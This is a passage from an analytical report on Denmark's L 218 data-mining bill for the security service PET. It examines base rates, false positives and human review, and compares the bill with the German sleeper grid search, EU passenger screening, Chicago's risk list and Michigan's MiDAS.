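The calculation also multiplies the software's 1 per cent error rate by the reviewer's 1 per cent, which is correct only if their errors are independent. Often they would not be. Suppose one false hit in ten comes from a wrong match or a wrong diagnosis, and the reviewer sees the same wrong record. If the reviewer clears only half of these 6,000 people, and 99 per cent of the rest, about 3,500 false hits remain and precision falls from 45 per cent to 12.

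An independent check therefore needs information that did not help to produce the hit. For a suspected false identity, an officer could ask the school or embassy that supposedly issued the papers. There is no comparable test for whether someone might one day become violent, so the officer would have to collect more information about the person's life. Under the bill, PET would generally have been unable to verify datasets from FE or foreign services, because it does not necessarily have access to their sources, according to Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 33 fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2025). PET would have had to correct an error once it reached a person's case, but by then the error may already have produced the hit.

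All of this assumes that reviewers form their own opinions instead of just trusting the software, and whether they do is a separate question about how people behave.

### When a false hit costs little

By Diderichsen's figures, the tool flags 111 innocent people for each real target. If an officer looked at each of them for a minute and took no further action, many people would find this acceptable for the sake of finding a terrorist. Shops and advertisers tolerate much worse precision because a wrong guess does the customer almost no harm.

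The ministry could point out that a hit would not allow PET to go straight to an arrest or a phone tap. Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 47 fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2025) explains that the scheme would not itself authorise criminal investigations or coercive measures, which would still have to satisfy the ordinary rules of criminal procedure.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that supported Total Information Awareness, wanted stricter guarantees than L 218 offered. It thought the programme could be safe if the law let a pattern match lead only to further investigation, gave people a robust way to correct false positives, and banned any use of the technology except against terrorism. L 218 would have met the first condition only in part and the other two hardly at all. PET could have used the datasets for all its tasks, and people who don't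 know they have been flagged can't ask for a correction.

If PET filed a case for every hit in Diderichsen's example, it would open about 60,000 cases, one for every hundred residents. PET would also search more than once. If it ran ten different searches, each with a false positive rate of 1 per cent and independent errors, it would flag about 570,000 innocent people at least once. The real number would be lower, because the same unusual people would be flagged repeatedly.

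It is also difficult to do a good second check without harming innocent people. A glance at the screen does them no harm but cannot clear 99 per cent of the false hits. A check that could do so might involve reading a person's posts, asking about her at work or requesting her medical file, and PET would have to do something similar to tens of thousands of innocent people.

### Does more data make it worse?

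Kristiansen argues that neither more data nor more computing power can solve the problem as long as terrorism is extremely rare, and that adding data makes the consequences worse. His argument holds for only some kinds of data.

Adding people to the search makes matters worse if they are less likely to be targets than the people already in it. Moving from the 20,000 forum writers to the whole population adds 400 targets and almost six million innocent people to the search. Slate's writer compared this to throwing more hay on the stack.

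Adding more traits about each person can also make software less accurate if it has to learn from Denmark's few terrorism cases, because it will find more chance patterns. Kristiansen adds that two models can perform almost identically in tests but very differently in use, because they have learned different irrelevant patterns. Modern methods can limit or prevent the loss of accuracy by ignoring weak traits, but they can't provide more cases to learn from.

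New evidence can nevertheless overcome a very low base rate. The account of Ragnhild Thorsager, the invented resident of Odense, had only one owner among six million people, which is a lower base rate than Kristiansen's six terrorists. Her rare name and her town were still enough for the software to match the account to her with 88 per cent probability. New evidence can also help in a search for targets. If PET narrowed Diderichsen's 60,534 hits using a clue that half of the targets have, but only one innocent person in 1,000, then 270 targets and 60 innocent people would remain, and about four in five of those hits would be right.

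Statisticians can count names, but nobody has found a trait that half of all terrorists share and only one in 1,000 other people has. Psychiatric records fall far short of that. Such clues may exist for spies with false papers, so adding data could help PET find them, even though it would do little to identify future attackers.

Relational data, which show how people are linked, may be another exception. According to a text on data mining published by EFF, an American digital-rights group, the vast majority of positives will be false when targets are very rare, but relational data may reduce the problem. If the software flags five people separately and they turn out to be in regular contact, that is more suspicious than five unconnected hits. But friends also tend to share opinions, neighbourhoods and habits, so the software may have flagged all five for the same innocent reason.

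The new clue must therefore be independent of the ones PET already has. Suppose the woman in Odense writes angry comments about arms exports, follows three peace groups, has signed a petition and was at a demonstration. Suppose each of these is ten times as common among targets as among other people. Software that treats them as independent clues multiplies her odds by ten four times, which raises her chance of being a target from one in 10,000 to one in two. But all four follow from her opposition to arms exports. If the software counts that opposition once, her chance rises to one in 1,000.

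## What comparable systems have produced

The Danish debate about L 218 relied on assumed error rates. Authorities elsewhere have used computers to pick people out of large populations, and some have counted the outcomes. The results range from a German search that found no terrorists to passenger screening that correctly recognises thousands of wanted people a year.

### The German search for sleepers

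After 11 September 2001 it emerged that several of the attackers had lived in Germany. The police feared that the country still had "sleepers", people who are ready to commit an attack and deliberately live lawfully and unremarkably until then. To find them, the German states and the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) carried out a *Rasterfahndung*, or grid search, in which police obtain registers from other bodies and search them for people who match a fixed profile.

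Since a sleeper behaves like everyone else, the profile had to rely on personal characteristics. A working group based it on what the security services knew about the Hamburg cell around Mohammed Atta. It covered Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students, lived legally in Germany, and either came from one of 26 mainly Muslim countries or had no clear nationality. The registers recorded religion only as Catholic, Protestant or other, so in practice the profile used "other" to cover Muslims.

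Martina Kant's *Nothing doing?* (2005) reconstructs Germany's nationwide search from the BKA's classified evaluation. The Federal Constitutional Court's decision *1 BvR 518/02* (2006), which upheld a Moroccan student's complaint against the search, gives exact counts for North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state.

| | Germany | North Rhine-Westphalia |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 8.3 million people | 5,233,721 records |
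| Fitted the profile | 31,988 | 11,004 |
| Also appeared in a comparison dataset | 3,450 | 816 |
| Police examined individually | 1,689 | 72 |
| Sleepers found | 0 | 0 |

In North Rhine-Westphalia the police took further measures against eight people, and none of these led to a criminal case.

The two columns show how much the results depend on the way police request data. About a fifth of Germans live in North Rhine-Westphalia, but the state accounted for well over half of the data. Its police obtained the details of every man born between October 1960 and October 1983 from all 396 registration offices and sorted them afterwards. The state also had nearly four times as many matches per resident as Bavaria, which had 2,053 matches in total. Part of that gap may be real, since the two states had different numbers of foreign students. But some states did not follow the agreed profile, and the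 BKA had to remove entries that plainly did not fit it, largely by hand.

Of the 11,004 people matched in North Rhine-Westphalia, 1,187, or about one in nine, did not fit the profile. Some were women, some were Christians or had no known religion, and two were German citizens.

The BKA then tried to shorten the list by comparing it with 96 other datasets, which had about four million entries. These covered people with flying licences, users of flight simulators, staff at nuclear power stations, drivers with permits for dangerous goods and customers of a firm that sold aviation supplies. The comparison produced 101,314 matches. Officers checked them by hand and kept 3,450, so about 97 per cent of the automatic matches had joined two different people or were duplicates.

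The main reason was a loose rule for linking records, which counted two entries as a match if two details agreed, such as name and date of birth, or name and country of birth. Many datasets had no date of birth, and clerks had spelled the same foreign names in different ways. The BKA concluded that Germany needed an unambiguous identifier for each person, such as a social security number or biometric data. Denmark already has such an identifier, but it would not help PET link Facebook accounts to people.

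The BKA marked 1,926 of the remaining entries as possible suspects. Of these, 825 came from the Goethe Institutes, which issue the German language certificates that many foreign students need for university. Everyone on the list was there partly because he had been a student, so this match repeated a trait the police had already used. Another 744 came from police databases, almost all from records officers had created after 11 September. Some of these men may have been in the files only because the police had started to take an interest in men like them.

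After a year and a half, the BKA wrote in its evaluation that the search had not achieved its aim of detecting more sleepers. Accounts differ on whether it produced anything else. According to DW's *German Sept. 11 Dragnet Reportedly Ineffective* (2004), which relays a report by the broadcaster ARD, the authorities followed up more than 19,000 leads and opened one investigation, which they later closed. The BKA told the Constitutional Court that the states had opened several investigations that used or arose from the results, and that the police had passed some unresolved cases to the domestic intelligence services. It also said that police and immigration authorities had been able to take measures that could disrupt preparations for an attack. The court remarked that nothing in this statement showed that the search had exposed a potential terrorist.

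Bavaria's state government defended the search in an answer published by the Bavarian Landtag (state parliament), arguing that if the checks found nobody, there was very probably no sleeper of the assumed type among the people checked. Schleswig-Holstein's government also defended it, telling its own Landtag that the negative result had let its police turn to other work and that the joint operation had kept up the pressure on extremists.

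This argument has some merit, because a police force that has just learned that mass murderers studied nearby has good reason to want to know whether there are more. But finding nobody is reassuring only to the extent that the checks could expose a sleeper, who by definition passes for harmless. If one of the 1,689 had been a sleeper, and a visit from the local police had an even chance of exposing him, there would have been a 50% chance that the police found nobody. The search also took a lot of work. North Rhine-Westphalia had assigned nearly 400 officers to it and the related inquiries by 2002. In Hesse, according to an answer in the records of the Hessischer Landtag, up to 30 people worked on the data at the state police office for about two weeks and some 20 more followed up cases, but nobody recorded the cost.

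The search also offered no reassurance about people who arrived after it ended or who fell outside its profile. In July 2006, two young Lebanese men who had come to Germany to study left suitcase bombs on trains from Cologne, but the bombs failed to explode. The men would probably have fitted the profile, but they arrived after the search had ended. In 2007, the police arrested the "Sauerland group", which was preparing car bombs. Two of its leading members were German-born converts to Islam, whom the profile would have excluded.

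A grid search had worked once before, in the late 1970s, when the BKA used one to find a Frankfurt flat belonging to the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, and arrested a member there. Horst Herold, then head of the BKA, later explained that the group rented flats under false names and paid the electricity bills in cash. The police took the roughly 18,000 customers in Frankfurt who paid that way and removed everyone whose name also appeared in another register, such as the list of residents or of car owners. Two names remained, one of a drug dealer and one that the group had invented.

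Herold's search succeeded because the police could test for a false identity using data unrelated to the original clue. The 2001 search had no comparable test. Herold's success did not last because, according to the BKA, the terrorists adapted once the method became known.

### Screening air passengers

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking details, known as passenger name records (PNR), to a police unit in each member state one to two days before departure. Software compares the records with databases of wanted people and of objects such as stolen passports, and with fixed profiles of suspicious travel, which the directive calls pre-determined criteria. Staff must review every automatic match before anyone acts on it.

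The European Commission (2020) found that in 2019 the software flagged 0.59 per cent of all passengers whose data the system had processed, and staff passed on 0.11 per cent to the police or another authority. On an aircraft with 180 passengers, that means about one person flagged per flight and one passed on to an authority every five flights. In 2018, the first year for which the Commission gives figures, the shares were 0.25 and 0.04 per cent. In both years, staff passed on fewer than one in five automatic hits after review.

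A match that survives the review is confirmed only in a narrow sense. The Commission's example of a false positive is a passenger who shares a name with a different person in a database. In such cases, staff check whether the software has identified the right person, not whether that person has done anything. They mostly correct linkage errors, and names, birth dates and booking data still produce several wrong matches for every right one.

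Germany publishes more detail than the Commission did. Its figures for 2023 to 2025 come from government answers to questions by the opposition party Die Linke. These are the Bundesregierung's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union* for 2023, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) for 2024, and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026) for 2025.

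| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers (frequent flyers count more than once) | 125.7 million | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Hits against databases | 377,363 | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Hits against patterns | 6,415 | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Passed on after review | 68,856 | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| of which concerned an object, not a person | 53,773 | 67,059 | 76,204 |
| Wanted person met at the airport | 9,800 | 10,426 | 12,819 |
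| of which arrests | 1,484 | 1,525 | 1,556 |

Hits probably appear to fall after 2023 because the counting changed. Since 2024 the government has counted cases instead of hits, and one case may combine several hits on the same passenger. For the same reason, the rise in the share that survived review, from 18 per cent in 2023 to 41 per cent in 2025, does not prove that the software improved.

The system clearly works as a way of finding people the police already want. Last year officers met 12,819 passengers who were the subject of an alert and confirmed that each was the right person. The Commission's success stories are similar. In one, the police wanted four gang members for kidnapping and trying to kill a 17-year-old, and the passenger data showed that one of them was on a flight from Asia. Officers arrested him on arrival and found his car at the airport. The car's navigation system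 led them to the victim's body.

Probably only about 0.017 per cent of passengers in 2022, or one in 6,000, were of interest to the police. In the preamble to their questions about 2023, the members of Die Linke gave a lower figure of 0.005 per cent because they divided 19,827 people by 424 million data records. Airlines send several records for each journey, and the higher estimate uses the 2023 average of about 3.6.

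Between 2023 and 2025 the number of passengers in the system rose by 41 per cent, as more airlines joined and Germany extended the screening to all routes from the rest of the EU. Arrests rose by only 5 per cent. People with a warrant against them may be less common on the added flights, or may have learned to travel another way. Three-quarters of the cases that staff passed on in 2025 concerned objects, and the government has no evaluation of their outcomes.

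### What the passenger patterns found

Database checks find people already known to the police. The patterns are closer to target discovery, because they are meant to find people the police do not yet know. The Commission lists some of the signs that member states use. A passenger may have booked through a travel agency that traffickers favour, taken a route that is longer and more expensive than necessary, packed luggage that does not suit the length of the stay, or had their ticket bought with a suspected trafficker's credit card.

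In October 2025 Germany had 83 patterns in use, of which 53 were for the federal police, 27 for customs and three for the BKA. They produced 4,615 hits that year, about one for every 38,000 passengers. Even if every hit was wrong, the false alarm rate was well below the one in 11,110 at which half of the hits would be right in Diderichsen's example. So the claim in Slate that no security technology could get below one false alarm in 1,000 is mistaken.

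A rate that low is possible because each pattern is narrow. On average, a pattern produced about 56 hits in the year. The police test each pattern on old passenger data before they use it, and by law they review it at least every six months. A search for a specific smuggling route can be that narrow, but a search for people who may become violent can be only if the police know what such people have in common.

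The German figures do not show how many pattern hits were correct. The government breaks down its results by type of alert in the police search systems, but a person flagged only by a pattern has no alert, and the government's answers include no separate count of results from patterns. The Commission reports that passenger data have led to the arrest of people previously unknown to the police, but gives no totals. In one case it describes, a unit noticed odd travel by people linked to a particular company and told organised crime investigators.

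The count is missing partly because of poor feedback. Police units in some member states told the Commission that they seldom heard what became of the names they passed on. The receiving authorities cited secrecy and data protection, or said that investigations took too long. One country reported that its authorities saw no legal basis for sending the results back. Without results, a unit cannot tell a good pattern from a bad one. PET would at least have had analysts and investigators in the same agency, which should make feedback easier.

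The German passenger data unit at the BKA has 100 staff, and another 145 run the technical side at a different agency. If the 100 did nothing but check the 247,000 cases of 2025, they would have about 40 minutes for each. They also answered requests for past travel data in individual cases, which rose from 3,788 in 2023 to 7,120 in 2025. These requests have grown much faster than arrests from screening.

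Passenger screening operates under limits that L 218 lacked. The directive bans processing data that reveal health, political opinions or religion, including in its screening patterns. Since a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the system may be used only against terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel, according to the European Data Protection Board's statement *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025). Germany now deletes nearly all records after six months.

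### Chicago's list of people at risk

From 2013 the Chicago Police Department kept a Strategic Subject List of people it thought most likely to shoot somebody or be shot. Shootings in Chicago are far more common than terrorism in Denmark, so the department had many past cases to learn from.

The first version of Chicago's list had 426 names. The software chose them mainly by looking for people who had been arrested with someone who later became a murder victim. A 2016 evaluation by RAND, an American research institute, compared the people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Of the 405 people murdered in Chicago in the year after the list came into use, three were on it.

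Three of the 426 people on the list were killed, a rate of 0.7 per cent. That is about 47 times the rate in the city as a whole, so the software had found a group in real danger. But the list was a poor guide to who would die, because 423 of the people on it were not killed and it left out 402 of the victims.

RAND also found that being on the list did not make people any more or less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers may have used the list to find leads in unsolved cases. It's also possible that the software was right about some of these people and helped police catch them, but the arrests alone don't show this, since they may have resulted from police attention and not from the crime. If the researchers' explanation is correct, police had begun using the list to find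 suspects for crimes that had already happened, which was not its purpose.

Later versions gave a score from 0 to 500 to a much larger group, and a file the city published in 2017 had nearly 400,000 people in it. The police reported in 2016 that their list included more than 70 per cent of the people shot that year and more than 80 per cent of those arrested for shootings, far higher shares than the earlier three out of 405. But if the list was already about as long as the published file, it had grown almost a thousandfold. Somewhat more than 4,000 people were shot in Chicago in 2016, so fewer than one in a hundred people on such a list would have been among them. The department could have found most of the same people by listing everybody it had recently arrested.

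The department stopped using the scores in November 2019. In January 2020 the city's inspector general reported in an advisory that the scores were unreliable, officers were badly trained to use them, and controls on access were weak, including for outside agencies. The scores also counted arrests that had never led to a conviction, so an earlier mistake by the police could raise a person's score.

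### Fraud accusations by computer

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to compare benefit claims with what employers reported and to decide which claimants had committed fraud. The state later reviewed its accusations, so unlike the German and Chicago police, it could say for certain how many of the people it flagged were innocent.

The review covered 62,784 findings of fraud and concluded that the state had wrongly accused people in about 44,000 cases. The error rate was 85 per cent for the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44 per cent for the 22,589 in which an employee had some part. An earlier check of 22,427 fully automatic cases had found that 93 per cent were wrong.

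Benefit fraud is more common than terrorism, so the base rate does not explain these results. Much of the trouble came from how MiDAS processed the data. Employers report pay by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread it evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns 6,500 dollars between New Year and the middle of February, loses her job, and claims benefits until the end of March. Spread over 13 weeks, her pay becomes 500 dollars a week, so she seems to have worked throughout the time she claimed to be unemployed, even though her employer's report and her claim are both accurate.

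MiDAS then sent such people questions, often to an online account they had stopped using, and treated silence as a sign of guilt. Fraud findings rose several times over while it ran. Without the review, the state would have had only those figures to judge the system by, and could easily have mistaken them for success.

The employees improved the results a good deal, which supports the case for a second check, but they were still wrong more than four times in ten. They worked from the same misleading comparison as the computer, and many of the people who could have explained it had never seen the questions.

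Australia's Robodebt scheme made almost the same mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 the government compared the annual income people reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income they reported when claiming benefits. It averaged the annual figure over 26 fortnights and demanded money back when the two figures differed, so anyone with irregular work could appear to have cheated. In 2020 the government promised to repay 721 million Australian dollars on 470,000 debts, and in 2023 a royal commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, called the scheme neither fair nor legal. Here too the records were mostly correct, but officials drew the wrong conclusions from joining them.

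Kristiansen compares PET's task with that of the Danish computer system that values homes for property tax. That system cost about 4.5 billion kroner, and in 2024 the parliamentary ombudsman sharply criticised its preliminary valuations. Journalists at the broadcaster DR also found widespread errors in the national building register. Kristiansen asks why PET should succeed with a far more complex task. The comparison is a little unfair, since a state may need to value every house but a security service can ignore most people. However, homeowners receive their valuations and complain when they are absurd, whereas the woman in Odense would receive nothing from PET, and this difference matters for all these systems.

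### Police data platforms now in use

Many police forces have since bought general platforms that join the records they already hold. Wilding, Clugston and Milmo report in *Rape victims could have health data and sexual history trawled by police* that Bedfordshire Police were making limited use of theirs, Nectar, and not yet using it for criminal investigations. The force used it mainly for Clare's Law, which gives people the right to ask whether a partner has a history of violence.

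Palantir, which sells the software, says it cut the time for these checks by 85 per cent, made them more accurate, and could double the number of people the police warn. If that is right, it is a real benefit, since a woman who waits weeks for an answer may be living with a dangerous man while she waits. But the company gave no figure for accuracy. The police said that an officer or staff member checks every result.

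Even an excellent result would be weak evidence of Nectar's value for target discovery, because a Clare's Law check starts with a named man and looks for violence the police have already recorded. When Nectar handles these requests, as when the passenger system searches for wanted people, the hard part is joining the right records to the right name. The force's internal memo shows that senior officers hoped to extend the platform to work against organised crime, and an evaluation of that work would be more relevant to PET. It would need to measure how often the software attached records to the wrong person and how many of the people it newly flagged proved to be involved in crime.

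The German states of Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria have police platforms that use Palantir's software. Before Bavaria put its version into use, the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology examined the source code. The state's interior ministry announced in 2023 that the institute had found no back doors. That finding addresses whether data could leak to the United States, but it doesn't show whether the software's connections lead officers to the right people.

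Hesse says its platform is used against gangs that blow up cash machines, among other targets. Success against these gangs is plausible because the explosions supply leads, such as a getaway car or a phone that was near two of the machines. To judge the platform, one would also need to know how many searches produced no useful leads and how many of the cases officers would have solved with the older tools.

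### How close these cases come to L 218

The table sets the systems beside the Danish plan. For the passenger data it separates the search for known people from the patterns.

| System | How rare the targets were | Past cases behind the method | Consequence of a hit | Hits that proved right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German search for sleepers | Unknown, perhaps none | One cell in Hamburg | Police check | None |
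| Passenger data, known people (Germany, 2025) | About 1 in 14,000 passengers | None needed | Check at the airport, sometimes arrest | About 4 in 10 passed review, patterns included |
| Passenger data, patterns | Unknown | Known smuggling and trafficking methods | Review, then perhaps a check | No separate figure |
| Chicago, first list | 1 resident in 6,700 murdered in a year | Many past shootings | Police attention, more arrests | 3 of 426 murdered within a year |
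| MiDAS | Much more common than terrorism | Not used; fixed rules | Demand for money and a penalty | 15% without staff, 56% with |
| L 218 | A handful to several hundred in six million | About 66 convictions | Possible inquiry by PET | – |

The German search is the closest comparison to the Danish plan. It joined registers covering a large part of the population to find a handful of people who may not have existed, and it had only one past case to work from. PET would have better identifiers and much better software, and it could read what people write, which the German police could not do in 2001. A post praising an attack is far stronger evidence than a degree course and a birthplace, so the German result doesn't predict how the social media half of the plan would perform. It is a more reliable guide to the health half, because a psychiatric diagnosis is much the same kind of clue as being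 a student from Morocco. None of these systems tested whether adding diagnoses helps. Chicago had far more past cases than Denmark, and police records that bore directly on violence, but its first list still missed more than 99 per cent of the victims. A PET score for future attackers would probably do worse. A hit would have milder consequences than in Michigan, where people could lose their wages after a finding of fraud, but people flagged by PET might never find out, whereas those in Michigan eventually learned that the state had accused them.

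## What happens to a person who is flagged

Suppose a search in PET's separate environment returns the woman in Odense. An officer opens her entry and sees a name, an age, a diagnosis from 2019, about forty comments that the software classifies as hostile, and perhaps a score. The screen may not show how uncertain the match and the diagnosis are.

The officer then decides whether PET should look into her. According to Justitsministeriet's walkthrough of the bill, PET may open an inquiry into a person if the inquiry must be assumed to matter for preventing or investigating terrorism and crimes against the state, or if PET needs it for its other tasks. The officer doesn't have to believe that she is dangerous. Danish law requires reasonable suspicion only for coercive measures such as phone tapping, which is also when a judge becomes involved.

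An officer reviewing a hit risks much more by wrongly dismissing it than by wrongly pursuing it. If he dismisses a hit on someone who later attacks a crowd, an inquiry will find his name in the log, whereas a harmless person on whom he opens a file will probably never find out. A careful officer will therefore tend to keep doubtful cases open.

Even if PET dismisses the hit, the next search can return her again. PET could prevent this by recording that it has cleared her, but it would then be keeping a record on someone it has no interest in.

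### Do reviewers correct the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment on it, carried out in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. Each cadet had ten or seven seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the cadet then received advice, right or wrong, that the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same test in 2022.

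In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Even so, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages are of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate from a regression that when the AI was wrong, a cadet had about an 8 per cent chance of following it and a member of the public about 18 per cent.

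Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people distrust machines more often than they trust them too much. That figure looks inflated. The number of rounds used to calculate it equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who kept their first answer because it was already right.

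If PET's officers did as well as the cadets and accepted only 8 per cent of false hits, about 4,800 of the roughly 60,000 false hits in Diderichsen's example would remain after the review. Even if the officers kept 90 per cent of the real targets, only one in eleven of the remaining people would be a target, compared with almost one in two if reviewers cleared 99 per cent of false hits. The comparison with the cadets is rough and probably overstates how well PET's officers would do, because they would have to judge people's intentions, which aren't visible the way an aircraft's wings are in a picture.

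Police officers seem to err in a different way. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers followed the advice when it agreed with their professional intuition, rather than trusting it blindly. Explaining the advice did not increase their trust in it.

Officers like these would usefully throw out absurd hits, but their review would also change who is left on the list. Suppose 1,000 innocent people are flagged and 200 of them fit an officer's idea of an extremist. If the officer wrongly keeps half of those 200 and 5 per cent of the other 800, 140 people remain, and 100 of them fit his idea. Their share of the list has risen from 20 to 71 per cent, and the list now seems more convincing than it did before the review. Whether the woman in Odense stays on the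 list would depend heavily on what the officer already thinks about psychosis and people who protest against arms exports.

Other studies suggest that reviewers show less automation bias in their own jobs than in laboratories. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work resembling their real jobs. However, most of the studies that found it asked people to make forecasts, as PET's reviewers would have to do.

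The best field evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault made the software show wrong risk scores. Staff overrode many of the errors, according to Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). They still had other information, including what the caller had just told them. Green is pessimistic about human oversight in general. He cites evidence that police followed an algorithm's incorrect advice even when their task was to oversee it and they were free to reject its advice, and that American judges often override such advice but usually make things worse by doing so. The record for judges is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the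 time, while several other studies found frequent overrides, and some judges did better than the algorithm.

To make a review more than a formality, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's, give written reasons whether they agree or disagree, and have enough time to think. Somebody should also check a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed. The cadets' results support telling reviewers how reliable the system is. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, so information about reliability influences trained people. PET could do all of this without a new law, but L 218 did not require any of it.

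### Acting on a wrong match

On the last night of 2008, a police officer in Bellaire, Texas, mistyped one character of a car's number plate. The computer matched the mistyped number to a different car, which was stolen, and automatically alerted other units. The driver, a 23-year-old Black man named Robert Tolan, had just parked outside his parents' house. The officer drew his gun and ordered Tolan to lie down. A second officer, responding to the alert, pushed Tolan's mother against the garage door and, when Tolan protested, shot him in the chest. Tolan, who was unarmed, survived.

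His case is one of nearly forty in a 2026 study by Rights & Security International and Privacy International, two campaign groups that went through the records of more than 130 American lawsuits over police use of large databases. Privacy International's summary of the study, *Dangerous data*, also mentions Nathaniel Maybin, a Black man who spent more than 17 months in a Philadelphia jail for an armed assault he did not commit.

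Lawsuits cannot show how often such errors happen, because they over-represent the worst outcomes. The two sides often disagreed about the facts, although the researchers relied on agreed facts where they could. American traffic police also carry guns and act on a database result within seconds, whereas a hit at PET would go to an analyst.

The Texan chain of events could still occur in Denmark, though more slowly. In Texas, the second officer acted on a message that did not include how the match had been made. Dataetisk Råd, the data ethics council, pointed out that L 218 would have given PET more opportunities to assist the ordinary police and pass information to other authorities. If PET told a police district that a woman in Odense was of concern, the officers there would be unlikely to receive the match weight.

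Privacy International also found cases where officers trusted a record that other evidence contradicted, and others where a clean record did not make them stop. This resembles the Dutch experiment, where officers gave weight to the database when it supported their own view.

### How attention creates evidence

A flag can also draw police attention that produces records seeming to confirm it. Kristian Lum and William Isaac made this argument about places in 2016, when they ran drug arrests from Oakland, California, through an algorithm that police forces used to choose where to patrol. Surveys suggested that people used drugs at similar rates across the city, but the police had made most of their arrests in poorer, largely Black and Latino areas, and the algorithm would have sent them back there. When Lum and Isaac added the extra arrests that those patrols would make, the algorithm rated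 crime in the same areas as even more likely.

In 2018 Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled the argument mathematically, using an urn with a red ball for one district and a blue ball for another. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol that district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. If a patrol finds a crime on 11 days out of 100 in the red district and on 10 out of 100 in the blue one, red balls accumulate slightly faster, so the police draw red more often, find more crime there and add still more red balls. In the long run they patrol the red district practically every day, although it has only a tenth more crime. Ensign and colleagues also showed that this can be corrected by giving less weight to a crime found in a district the more likely the police were to patrol it anyway.

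Later work found that the feedback loop is possible but not inevitable. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) studied a randomised trial of predictive patrols in Los Angeles. The police made more arrests in the places the software chose, but no more than the higher crime there would explain, and the ethnic mix of those arrested did not change significantly. The trial lasted only months, though, so years of skewed records could not build up.

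People, like the algorithm, tend to take crime figures at face value, even though police see only some crimes and see more of them in some places than in others. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, found this tendency in a test of 182 captains of Colombia's national police, who routinely use reported crime to decide where to send patrols.

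The feedback loop is probably stronger for people than for districts, because residents report crimes even in a district that nobody patrols, but nobody reports an unflagged person's old Facebook posts. Suppose PET flags 1,000 innocent people and officers read everything they have posted. If one in twenty has ever written something that would alarm a suspicious reader, such as a bad joke about a minister, the officers will find 50 such people. They will find nothing on 1,000 similar people whom the software did not flag, because they will not look. Anyone who compared the files would conclude that the software had picked out the dangerous people. To test that conclusion, PET would have to read the posts of unflagged people just as closely, which means investigating people at random.

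Some of these findings could also end up back in the data. In Chicago, arrests that never led to a conviction raised people's scores. L 218 would have blocked the most direct way for this to happen, because PET could have combined its own files with a large dataset only if the ordinary rules allowed it. But if PET asked a municipality about the woman in Odense, a caseworker might make a note of the call, and that note might appear in the next extract from the municipality's records.

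### Consequences without a charge

PET mostly works to prevent crimes, so much of what it does to people never reaches a criminal court. In its example of the boys on the gaming platform, the mild cases would lead to a school visit or a conversation, which would be harmless for many teenagers and helpful for some. Being on record can have more serious effects. *Counterterrorism and children's data*, by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, describes children on security databases and watchlists who may, on suspicion alone, face travel restrictions, detention, obstacles to education and work, and difficulty in seeking asylum. Security services also share such data across borders, and a correction in one country does not necessarily reach the others.

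The most serious Danish consequence would come from a separate bill on ankle tags, which Wammen confirmed in August and which would apply whether or not the plan for large datasets returns. It is aimed at convicted terrorists and radicalised people. The measures B.T. lists include GPS ankle tags, bans on contacting certain people or staying in certain places, limits on internet and mobile phone use, and orders to undergo psychological or psychiatric treatment. In some cases the state could impose them on people over 15 with no conviction, if PET judges them especially dangerous and radicalised.

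PET expects the bill to cover about 10 to 15 people a year, a figure it calls very uncertain. According to PET, most would be people with terrorism convictions or other prisoners who became radicalised in prison (Hougaard 2026). PET would propose measures against people without a conviction only in quite extraordinary cases, when it could not counter the threat in any other way, and the courts would decide (Hougaard 2026). That suggests the bill would cover a handful of unconvicted people at most, presumably ones PET has followed for some time.

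The measures would apply to few people, but they come close to punishment. The association of defence lawyers objected that everyone is innocent until a court finds otherwise. The council of the Danish bar called it extremely controversial that the proposal does not clearly define radicalisation. The missing definition would also be a problem for a search, since an analyst has to tell the software what to look for. If PET used "radicalised" loosely when it searched and strictly when it went to court, most of the people it found would never be given an ankle tag, but PET would still have a file on them.

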